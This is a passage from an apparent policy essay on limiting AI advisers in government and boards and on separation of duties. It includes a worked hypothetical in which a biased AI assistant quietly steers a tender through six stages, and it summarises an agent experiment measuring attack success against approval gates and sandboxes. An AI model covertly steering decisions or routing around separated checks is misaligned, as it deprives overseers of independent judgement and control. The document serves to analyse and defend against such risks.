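The model also assumes that the person's ability to do the task alone never declines, but people who stop practising a task usually get worse at it. Her own judgement may then be a poor substitute for the advice, even after her reliance has fallen. This loss of skill can happen even if the adviser does nothing to encourage it, and neither a cap nor a reset addresses it.

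Finally, a single number represents a person's compliance across all kinds of decisions. Someone may follow an AI system on nearly every question of wording but never on appointments, or trust it on economics and ignore it on defence. Two ministers with a reliance of 0.3 could be in very different positions if one accepts the adviser's edits to routine letters and the other accepts its choice of senior staff.

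## Limits on what AI may do in governance decisions

An organisation may object to an AI adviser influencing appointments but accept its influence on the wording of letters, so it can give the system a different role in each. The roles range from none to making the decision. The table starts with the strictest limit, on the assumption that people keep to it.

| What the AI may do | Formal authority withheld | Real authority the AI may still have |
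|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All of it | Little, unless AI has already shaped what people know or believe |
| Analyse, but not recommend | The right to propose or decide | Control over which facts people see and how they see them |
| Recommend, but not vote | The right to take part in the decision | Control over the options as well, and over the outcome if people accept every proposal |
| Vote as one member of a group | The right to decide alone | Its own vote, and influence over the other votes |
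| Decide | None, though people may keep the power to overrule it | The outcome, unless someone intervenes |

### What each role leaves to the adviser

A ban on AI input resembles the rule for jurors in England and Wales, who commit an offence if they research their own case. The rule restricts the information jurors receive without reducing their power to decide. A minister under a similar rule would work from papers written by people. The ban has to cover her staff too, because an aide who asks a chatbot to draft one of those papers again lets the system select which facts she sees.

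Such a ban may be hard to enforce. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, which grows out of conventions among staff. If a ban slows people down, some of them will probably use AI without saying so, and the organisation will have no record of its influence on decisions.

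Governments already use AI widely for analysis. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes how British officials ran a tool called Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. By the government's account, Consult sorted the responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. That is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read every one. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and New Zealand's parliamentary drafters have tested it on explanatory notes. None of these systems recommends a policy, but Stokel-Walker points out that the method of filtering becomes part of the decision. A minister who reads a list of themes will not notice an argument that the tool has merged into a larger one.

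An adviser that makes recommendations also influences which options people consider. International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, has made an AI system called Aiden Insight an observer on its board. The system follows the directors' discussion and offers analysis and proposals as they talk (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*). Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system could not be a director there. But Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from carefully chosen experts. If an officer's report repeats an AI system's recommendation, all the directors may follow it without breaking the natural-person rule.

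Taking away an AI board member's vote but letting it keep briefing the other members would remove the smaller part of its influence. On a board of eight, its vote can change the result only when the other seven are almost evenly split, whereas its analysis can affect every decision if all seven read it beforehand.

### Laws that reserve the decision for people

Most existing legal limits apply at the last step, where an AI system would decide alone. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people in the European Union have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. The article protects the people affected by the decision, such as loan applicants, and was not designed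 to protect the judgement of the official who signs it. However, European data protection authorities insist that a token signature is not enough and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the remaining gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. They considered who had real authority over the loan, rather than only the bank's formal authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are permitted.

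California's legislators took a similar approach to employment in 2026, with a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and included no means of verification. It also did not rule out using AI to detect a supposed attack, estimate its size and list possible responses for a leader with minutes to choose.

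Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. For some biometric systems, two people must confirm a match. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

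Even then, Article 14 will miss much of the advice that matters for capture. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, policing and help for judges in applying the law, but not general advice to a minister or a company board, so a chatbot that helps a cabinet choose its priorities will usually fall outside the article. Where the article does apply, making people aware of over-reliance may not do much to reduce it. In the Bayreuth fund experiment, investors who knew that the adviser's owner had an interest followed the adviser as closely as those who did not.

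### Three AI systems with high office

Some organisations have instead given AI systems positions that people normally hold. In Albania, Kazakhstan and Japan, the systems appear to have had much less power than their titles suggest.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. It would manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's online portal. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* notes that observers regard the appointment as symbolic, since the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. Rama has said that his government was delegating only the fast processing of data to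 Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* also reports that officials will not leave procurement to Diella alone.

A year after the appointment, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications were barely finished, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Diella therefore seems unlikely to have awarded any contracts. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, still described AI in procurement as a goal for the following year in a government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca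 artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. When Rama presented a new procurement system, he promised that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions, according to his speech in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

Replacing a corruptible official with an AI system moves the opportunity for corruption to whoever controls the system, as the case of Diella shows. Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that software has no friends or cousins to favour, but prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella over allegations that the agency's managers rigged tenders for a criminal group. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this.

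Another Albanian plan gives AI no office but could pose a greater risk of capture. The government expects to have 83 AI assistants by the end of 2026, each working for one member of parliament. The assistants would brief members on sessions they had missed and suggest responses during debates, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*. Members would still cast every vote, but if the assistants share one underlying model, that model would be briefing and advising 83 legislators.

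Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further, at least formally. On 26 September 2025 its board gained an AI member called SKAI, which Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The fund's engineers had loaded it with the board's documents from 2008 onwards. Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes only one contribution from SKAI, which a competent analyst could also have made. At its first meeting, SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75 per cent in nine months, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that they would exceed the annual plan.

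SKAI took part in six of the seven Samruk-Kazyna board meetings held after it joined. The attendance table in the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees* does not show whether or how it voted. In the same document, the fund says the board uses AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations to support decisions.

SKAI's legal position is also uncertain. Ospanov points out that under Kazakh company law only a natural person may be a director, and a director may not delegate the work to others. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, so a person would have to do it, which is a practical difficulty because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote. The fund replied to a shareholders' association that its own statute lets the government elect the board. In Ospanov's view, that provision covers who chooses the directors and does not change who is eligible. He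 advises investors to ask for written assurances in case a court overturns a board decision on procedural grounds.

Official descriptions of SKAI have become more modest. The fund had told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as a member without counting it among the four independent ones. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a chapter in the draft Hong Kong listing document of Kazakhstan's state railway, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". The fund also uses more than 35 AI agents in areas such as finance, procurement and legal support, and plans to extend them to its portfolio companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of AI support for up to 70 per cent of decisions within two years. This would affect far more decisions than SKAI's single vote, which has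 drawn lawyers' attention.

The smallest case is Path to Rebirth, a Japanese party that had failed to win a seat in two elections when its founder left in 2025. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student of AI, won the contest to succeed him and announced that the new leader would be an AI in the form of a chatbot penguin (Lau and Asada, *AI have a dream?*). Okumura remained the nominal leader. The AI would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among its members, who could keep their own politics (TRT World, *Japan political party turns to AI leadership after founder quits*).

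By March 2026 the party's members were still voting on whether to invest in developing the AI. Aya Yoshida, a former candidate, voted against it and then left the party. She said she still had the impression that an AI leader would make it unclear who was responsible, as reported in J-CAST's *「再生の道」元衆院選候補、吉田綾氏が離党を表明 「AI党首」に違和感、「責任の所在がどうしても曖昧に」* (2026). None of the three cases yet shows what happens when an AI system holds formal power over important decisions.

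### Why a human signature is not enough

Requiring a human to make the decision protects only formal authority, which a captured decision-maker still has. The Bayreuth investors, for instance, made every final decision themselves, but the chatbot still led many of them to choose the worse fund.

An official's right to refuse an AI system's recommendations is of little use if she cannot tell when to refuse. If she has sixty recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, which may be enough to read a summary but not to examine the evidence behind it. She may also risk more by refusing than by accepting. If she overrules the system and the result is bad, her colleagues will ask why she ignored it, whereas if she accepts a bad recommendation, she can say she followed the usual procedure. Over time, this gives even a conscientious official a reason to refuse less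 often.

A human signature can also make capture harder to detect. An auditor knows which decisions to attribute to a system that decides openly, but once a person approves each one, the records show human decisions and the auditor has to reconstruct how much the person contributed. Organisations that require human approval therefore need to record the AI's recommendation and what the person did with it. Stokel-Walker reports that Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, a British research body on parliament, argues that officials should declare when and how they used AI, which would provide part of this record.

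### Committing before seeing the advice

Other limits try to weaken the adviser's influence without changing its role. For example, an official can write down her judgement and reasons before she sees the recommendation. She can then compare the advice with her own view, and the organisation has a record of how often she changes her mind and in which direction.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar measures on 199 people making decisions about nutrition. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. Participants still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they preferred the designs that helped them least.

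Professionals who answer before seeing an AI's advice may become too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a reading first did not make them slower.

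A more recent trial suggests that doctors still benefit from good advice when they give their own assessment first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with conventional resources or with an AI system built on GPT. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own assessment first scored 82 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With conventional resources the average was 75 per cent, and the AI alone scored 90. Committing first therefore lowered these doctors' scores little, if at all. But nobody had instructed the AI to mislead them, so the trial did not test how well the practice protects against an adviser that misleads.

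Recording an opinion before consulting an AI is far from a guarantee against being swayed by it. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann, all participants stated an opinion before talking to the AI, and it still shifted their views. Neither study included people who had not stated an opinion first, so neither measures how much doing so helps.

All these experiments were too short to reveal a problem that slow influence creates. After a year with the same adviser, an official may begin to write down, as her own first judgement, what she expects it to recommend. Her first judgements will then match its advice more and more often, and the record will make her look independent because she rarely changes her mind. The same record would result if she had learned from the adviser and become better at her job. To tell the two apart, the organisation needs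 another standard, such as the results of her decisions or the judgement of someone who has not worked with the system.

### Shorter, slower and only on request

An organisation can also limit how much an adviser writes and how fast. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the length and speed of elite debaters, its advantage over them disappeared. At the debaters' pace, a message of the AI's usual length would have taken more than eight minutes. A department could allow its adviser one page per question and deliver each answer after a fixed delay. Such a limit is cruder than the cap on reliance in Oberman's model, but word counts are easier to check than reliance, which nobody can observe directly.

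The limit reduced the AI's persuasiveness only to about that of a champion debater. It also makes the adviser's choice of facts matter more, because an adviser that may mention only five facts has to leave out more than one that may mention fifteen. This is a minor loss when an official wants a short opinion on a question she already understands, but on an unfamiliar question she may need the omitted facts to notice that the advice is poor. Letting her open the underlying documents would help, as long as the adviser doesn't choose which ones.

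A ban on unsolicited advice lets an AI adviser answer an official's questions but not raise subjects itself. The official then decides what deserves her attention, and the adviser cannot repeatedly warn her, unprompted, about a colleague. It can still influence her through how it answers. It might also end each answer by suggesting a next question, so the ban has to cover these suggestions too.

The ban would also suppress useful warnings. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found errors in draft legislation. The errors let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month, according to Stokel-Walker. Nobody in government had asked about them. One compromise is to permit unsolicited messages only about errors that a person can verify, such as a wrong figure or a contradiction between two clauses, and to send these messages to a records office instead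 of the leader. No one appears to have tested such a rule.

### Decisions made without AI

A narrower version of the ban on AI input reserves some decisions for people working without AI. Oberman's model suggests that irreversible decisions, such as closing a statistics office or dismissing an experienced deputy, are the obvious candidates. The people deciding must also receive facts that the system has not selected, or they will be working without AI only at the final stage of the process.

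An organisation that expects its staff to take over from an AI adviser one day also has reason to reserve a few ordinary decisions for them, so that they stay in practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop, and policy judgement may not decline in the same way as a visual skill.

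If the organisation picks these ordinary decisions at random, it can also measure its adviser's influence. Suppose the system writes a recommendation for every case, but one recommendation in ten stays sealed until the official has decided. Among cases in which the system favours approval, officials approve 90 per cent when they see its recommendation and 70 per cent when they don't. The advice has turned two thirds of the likely refusals (20 out of every 30) into approvals. The organisation can then compare the results of both groups to find out whether the advice improved them.

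The measurement covers only the effect of seeing the recommendation in that case. If the adviser has already changed what officials believe about a subject, those beliefs also affect their decisions in the sealed cases. If the difference between the two groups shrinks, it could mean that officials are relying on the system less, or that they have absorbed its views.

### What it costs to restrict a competent adviser

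Organisations that restrict a good AI adviser lose speed and quality compared with those that do not. Samruk-Kazyna reports that an AI system for oilfields has cut the time to prepare decisions about water injection from 40 hours to two. British officials estimate that wider use of Consult would save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year. In the diagnosis trial, doctors working without AI scored seven to ten points lower than those with it. If competition eliminates organisations that accept such losses, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a strict limit would protect only those able to withstand them.

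The objection is weaker against limits on a few decisions than against a general ban. If an organisation's decisions were right 85 per cent of the time with AI and 75 per cent without it, as in the diagnosis trial, it could make one decision in twenty without AI and still be right 84.5 per cent of the time. Critics can fairly answer that these would be the most important decisions, where errors do the most harm and good advice helps most.

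Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how likely the adviser is to steer these decisions wrongly. Suppose people follow its advice and a steered decision is always wrong. If a steered error does the same harm as an honest one, reserving the decision is worthwhile when the chance of steering exceeds about 12 per cent. Many organisations would reasonably reject the restriction at such a high threshold. If a steered error does ten times the harm, because it serves an adversary or cannot be undone, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the dispute, since nobody has measured the chance of steering. Still, they suggest that the risk of rare, severe harm, rather than ordinary AI mistakes, would justify reserving decisions.

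Some of the competitive pressure also disappears when everyone faces the same limit. Delaware's natural-person rule does not put one Delaware company at a disadvantage to another. The US–China statement on nuclear weapons shows that even rivals may endorse a common limit if both fear what would happen without it, although neither can be sure that the other complies. A department with no competitors is under even less pressure and can often wait a day for a human opinion.

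Another reply is to let the limit change with the evidence. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule for organisations that receive both an AI recommendation and one from an independently validated process, the reference. The organisation acts on a weighted mixture:

action = w · (AI recommendation) + (1 − w) · (reference recommendation)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It depends mainly on the AI's record and the risk involved, and much less on the AI's stated confidence. In simulations, Dixon compared this adaptive rule with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight. The adaptive rule did best when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the reference did best. The drawback of a fixed limit is that it restricts a good adviser as much as a bad one. The mixture suits investments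 better than appointments, however, because a decision to appoint or dismiss someone cannot be divided.

The adaptive rule has two weaknesses against slow influence. An adviser that gives excellent advice for a long time will earn a high weight, and would still have that weight when it began to steer decisions. The rule also requires the reference to remain independent. If the staff who prepare it use the same AI and follow it in a share ε of their judgements, the AI's total weight is w + (1 − w)ε. With w at 0.3 and ε at 0.5, the total is 0.65, so the organisation would be giving the AI almost two thirds of the say while believing it was giving less than a third.

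Herrmann describes a choice between using only AI that has proved reliable and using less reliable AI under strict human oversight. Capture is a greater concern with the reliable AI, because people have less reason to keep checking an adviser that is nearly always right.

### How the limits hold against slow influence

Limits on an AI's role are poor at catching influence made up of individually reasonable steps. An AI adviser confined to analysis can shift a policy over a year without ever exceeding its role. Written first judgements and sealed recommendations work better because they reveal patterns across many decisions. But they mostly measure the advice's immediate effect on readers, and miss changes in belief that have already taken place.

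Nearly all the limits depend on people whose judgement the adviser may have shaped. Officials decide which matters are important enough to reserve for people, and a trusted adviser could persuade them that they have reserved too many. A limit in a statute or a company's charter is harder to weaken than one that a manager can waive, since changing it requires the consent of people outside the office. It also helps to select at random the cases that people decide without the adviser, because then neither the official nor the adviser chooses them.

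A ban on AI input preserves a source of information outside the adviser's control only if it covers the decision-makers' staff, papers and data. An organisation can afford such a ban for only a small number of decisions. For the rest, it has to pay separately for independent analysts and figures, and none of the laws described here requires a government or company to do so for its own leaders.

A board can quickly remove an AI member's vote and forbid it from making recommendations, but the directors will keep the opinions they formed while it was advising them. Regular work without AI can preserve enough of their skill to revise those opinions, provided they start this work before the skill is lost.

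## Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that different people or systems define a problem, collect the evidence and judge the result. It is needed because limits on what an AI system may do normally apply to one role at a time. An organisation could respect every such limit and still use one system for all three tasks, with the system acting only as an analyst in each.

### From the ledger to the computer

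Accountants traditionally separate four duties: authorising a transaction, recording it, keeping custody of the money or goods, and checking the records against what is there. Suppose a clerk receives customers' payments and also keeps their accounts. She can pocket £500 and write off the customer's debt, and nobody will see a discrepancy. If a colleague keeps the accounts, the debt stays open and someone will chase it. The clerk then needs the colleague's help, and he may refuse or report her. Governments have long used similar divisions. In imperial China, one department drafted, a second reviewed and a third executed. This arrangement inspired the design for controlling AI agents in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026).

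In 1987 David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned the accountants' practice of separating duties into rules for computer systems. They argued that military security mostly protects secrets, while businesses care more about keeping records correct. In their scheme, staff can change important records only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which records. Somebody has to check that this list separates duties, and whoever approves a program may not run it.

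Clark and Wilson's example was a purchase with four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice and authorising payment. An employee who performs all four can pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrive. If four people perform them, the records will match reality unless some of the four conspire. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together. Their paper prompted a workshop in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

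Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It separated duties sensibly but broke Clark and Wilson's rules. Nash and Poland also discussed dynamic separation, in which a person's permissions depend on what she has already done. For example, a clerk may enter one payment and approve another, but may not enter and approve the same payment. An organisation that applies this rule to AI has to decide whether a fresh copy of the same system counts as a different clerk.

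The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes separation of duties as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Organisations must identify which duties to separate and set access rights to match. In particular, staff who administer access should not also administer audits. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so the control is not meant to stop people who work together.

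Three officials holding three duties would satisfy a literal reading of AC-5, even if one AI system drafted all their work. Unlike the next control in the catalogue, on minimum access rights, AC-5 does not explicitly cover software processes acting for users. NIST does advise organisations to consider all their systems together when applying AC-5, because violations can span several of them. For software that filters data between security domains, NIST defines independence more strictly, as having a different code base and supporting libraries and running in separate processes. Two copies of one AI model would not be independent by that standard.

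NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI, with proposed guidelines for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The guidelines concentrate on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An adviser could respect all three and still steer its users through a one-sided summary, without revealing a secret or altering a record.

### When separated people collude

The economist Jean Tirole analysed collusion inside organisations in 1986. In his model, a principal employs a supervisor to report on an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the agent money. She cannot forge evidence, but she can hide it, and the agent may pay her to do so.

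Suppose a supplier will make an extra £100,000 if a ministry never learns how low its costs are, and an inspector finds out. The supplier would pay up to £100,000 for her silence. Secret payments are risky and awkward, so suppose that such a bribe is worth only 60 per cent of its value to her. The ministry can then prevent the deal by offering her at least £60,000 for an honest report. In general, the reward must satisfy

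reward ≥ k × stake

where the stake is what the agent gains from her silence and k is the share of a bribe's value that reaches her. The ministry can also reduce the stake. If it rewrites the contract so that hidden low costs bring the supplier only £50,000, a reward of £30,000 is enough.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort used a model in 1999 to show why a government might split one regulator into two. A single regulator with all the evidence about a firm knows what her silence is worth to it and can charge the full amount. Two regulators with half the evidence each are in a weaker position, because neither knows what the other has found. The firm and each regulator must bargain without knowing how much the silence will gain them, so some corrupt deals fail, and the government can deter the rest more cheaply. This advantage lasts only while the regulators keep their findings from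 each other.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a survey by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), reports that collusion is easier to sustain among a few actors who deal with each other repeatedly, share large gains, and can detect and punish cheats. Barriers to outsiders and weak external monitoring also help it last.

An AI system that serves two offices can defeat their separation without meeting any of these conditions. If a supplier has biased the model towards one firm, the copies in the purchasing and audit offices will both favour that firm, even if they exchange no messages or bribes. Economists would hardly call this collusion, because nobody has agreed to anything. Rewarding honest reporting has no obvious effect on this shared bias. The Laffont–Martimort result is more useful here, because an organisation can still control what each copy can access.

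### What one adviser can do at every stage

A decision that involves advice has more stages than a payment: framing the question, gathering evidence, proposing options, deciding, carrying out the decision and reviewing the outcome. The last three correspond roughly to the accountants' authorising, custody and checking. The first three have no close counterpart, because an accountant usually starts from a request that someone else has already formulated. An adviser without formal authority can also have the most influence in these first three stages.

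Suppose a health ministry wants a new system for patient records and two firms bid. Alder is expensive but connects hospitals well, so it scores 60 out of 100 on price and 90 on integration. Birch is cheaper but less integrated, so it scores 90 on price and 60 on integration. The ministry normally weights price at 60 per cent and integration at 40 per cent. An AI assistant favours Alder, perhaps because of a hidden instruction or a bias in its training data.

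| Weights and scores | Alder's total | Birch's total |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weights, honest scores | 72 | 78 |
| Usual weights, Alder's integration score raised to 100 | 76 | 78 |
| Equal weights, honest scores | 75 | 75 |
| Equal weights, Alder's integration score raised to 91 | 75.5 | 75 |

If the assistant only scores the bids, it cannot make Alder win by exaggerating its integration, even with full marks. It would also have to distort another score, and Birch might challenge that. If it only proposes the weights, it has to bring price below half, and the officials who wrote the brief can ask why it departed from the usual rule. At every stage together, it can reach the same result in smaller steps:

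1. It drafts the brief. The ministry needs "one seamless record for every patient", it writes, where a colleague might have written "affordable records that hospitals can exchange". Both are fair descriptions.
2. It gathers evidence, and includes several true cases in which poorly connected systems harmed patients. It leaves out hospitals that overspent on integration.
3. It proposes equal weights and cites the brief and the evidence as reasons.
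4. It scores the bids for the committee, and gives Alder 91 for integration instead of 90. The committee approves the result.
5. It manages the contract. When Alder asks for more money to connect old equipment, the assistant advises that the request is consistent with the brief.
6. Two years later it reviews the project against the brief, finds that the records are indeed seamless, and recommends equal weights for the next tender.

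No document in the file is false, and the one questionable number is off by a single point. Because the assistant worked on all six stages, people judged each later step against material it had written, whereas at any single stage it would have had to convince someone who held independent material. The review also feeds into the next brief, so a bias in one tender becomes normal practice in another.

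This invented example depends on the bids being close. If Birch had scored 80 on integration, it would have led by 86 to 72 under the usual weights and by 85 to 75 under equal ones, and a one-point distortion would not have changed the outcome. A biased adviser can therefore have the most influence when the honest arguments are nearly balanced, which is also when officials most want advice.

Full separation would require six teams with their own sources, which few organisations could afford. A ministry that can protect only two stages should probably choose the brief and the review. The brief determines which evidence counts as relevant, and the review is the only stage that compares the decision with what happened. The ministry could then use AI more freely in the stages between them, since people would have set the standard and would test the result.

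### One model behind several offices

A ministry may have separate offices for purchasing, finance, law and audit, but if staff in all four prepare their papers with the same AI assistant, the assistant recombines duties that were meant to be separate. This is realistic because one contract is cheaper and easier to manage than four. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund already has AI agents in several departments, though this doesn't show that they share a model.

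When four offices in a ministry use the same AI assistant, the right safeguard depends on what they share. If they share the assistant's memory, it can carry its account of a case from purchasing into audit, which the ministry can prevent by giving each office a separate memory. A hidden instruction from the supplier would still reach all four offices, so the ministry would also need to buy from more than one supplier. Even then, the offices may all rely on the same evidence file, and changing the software will not add anything to it. Different models can also make the same mistakes, which is a problem for second opinions too.

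The weakness is more direct when software agents issue approvals. Jing quotes an industry analysis by the firm Kovrr, which observes that a human cannot approve her own request but that agents can, "by routing through each other". Suppose a purchasing agent needs consent from a budget agent, and both obey the same manager. The log will record two approvals although only one person wanted the purchase. Requiring the approver to have a different account does not help, because each agent has its own. The organisation has to trace each agent to the person who controls it and the model it runs on.

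### What experiments with agents show

Jing tested separation of duties on AI agents that can operate a computer. A planner drafts each action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor performs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot alter the gate, its rules or the log. In a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7 per cent of the time under the full arrangement.

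Part of that reduction came from a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks many actions even if the gate approves them. Without the sandbox, the rate was 30.8 per cent. The arrangement also refused six of 54 harmless tasks (11.1 per cent). The 7.7 per cent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real one, five (7.6 per cent) succeeded, but none of them was among the five that the simulation predicted. This makes the overall figure more trustworthy than any forecast about a particular attack. Jing is an independent researcher whose paper is still under submission, and nobody appears to have replicated the results.

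Jing instructed three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, but they still permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. This supports enforcing the approval rule outside the model, where a persuasive request cannot change it.

In an early version of Jing's approval gate, someone could change a file after the gate had approved it, and in a later version an approval could be used twice. Jing fixed both faults by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and letting it work only once. A ministry could do the same with advice, so that an official's signature covers one version of a recommendation and its annexes. If the assistant later revised the evidence, the recommendation would need a new signature.

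The rest transfers less well, because fixed rules can check only what someone can specify in advance. A gate can confirm that a tender was open for 30 days or that the price stayed below a ceiling, but not that "one seamless record" was a fair description of what hospitals needed. Jing also excluded collusion between agents and tested nothing over weeks or months. The experiment did not measure what happens when an agent asks a person for wider access, although Jing notes that "humans are persuadable", and persuasion is an adviser's main route to influence.

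### Borrowing rules against cartels

Idowu and colleagues draw on the methods governments use against price-fixing and bid-rigging, which they group into sanctions, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design and governance. They propose an AI version of each but did not test the proposals. The studies they cite mostly concern agents that set prices. In these studies, penalties reduced collusion in a simulation, and a greater variety of algorithms reduced it among language-model agents.

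Several proposals would suit an organisation that takes AI advice. The team that improves an agent's performance should not set the thresholds for detecting its misconduct, because strict thresholds make the team's work look worse. Agents in different offices can receive different, partly overlapping information, much as Laffont and Martimort's regulators do. Using models from different developers reduces the chance that they all settle on the same answer. Audits should include some randomly chosen cases, so that an agent cannot behave well only when it expects a check.

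Public procurement offers two further precedents. Some construction projects employ a probity adviser, who attends meetings and bid evaluations only to observe conduct. Bidders may also have to certify that they prepared their bids without consulting competitors, which makes a later prosecution easier, though it does not prevent contact. A ministry could similarly ask its own staff to certify which AI systems they used for the brief, the scoring and the review. This would take little effort and would at least show whether these stages relied on the same system.

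Sanctions designed for companies transfer poorly to AI models. A company banned from public contracts loses money, but a developer can change a banned model slightly and release it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues add that similar behaviour does not prove coordination, because models with similar training may respond alike. In the records tender, four offices might recommend Alder because the same bias affected them all, or because Alder was the better choice. The ministry cannot tell which from their agreement alone, so it needs someone to look at the results.

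### An independent reviewer of outcomes

A reviewer who compares decisions with their results can use facts that did not come from the adviser. For the records system, she could find out what hospitals paid per patient, how long staff now spend on data entry, and how Birch's system performed elsewhere. To be independent of the assistant, she has to get these figures herself and set her criteria before the results come in. If she judges the decision only against the original brief, she will repeat the sixth step of the example, even if she uses no AI.

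Her main disadvantage is that she sees the results late, when the ministry may have spent most of the money and several later tenders may have followed the same pattern. A single bad result also proves little, because sound decisions sometimes turn out badly. She can learn more from looking at many decisions together, for example by checking whether projects that the assistant recommended overspend more often than others.

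The most prominent current attempt to separate checking from operation applies to the companies that build AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six of these companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that he described as "self-policing". The accord has four layers: each company monitors its models, an internal team verifies that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor. An auditor who finds a fault can therefore report it to directors without going through the engineers responsible.

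It is less clear how independent the auditor will be. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could then audit them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the greatest risks. Desai's own firm sells such assessments and would gain from strict entry requirements for auditors, but the conflicts she describes are the ones that separation of duties is meant to prevent.

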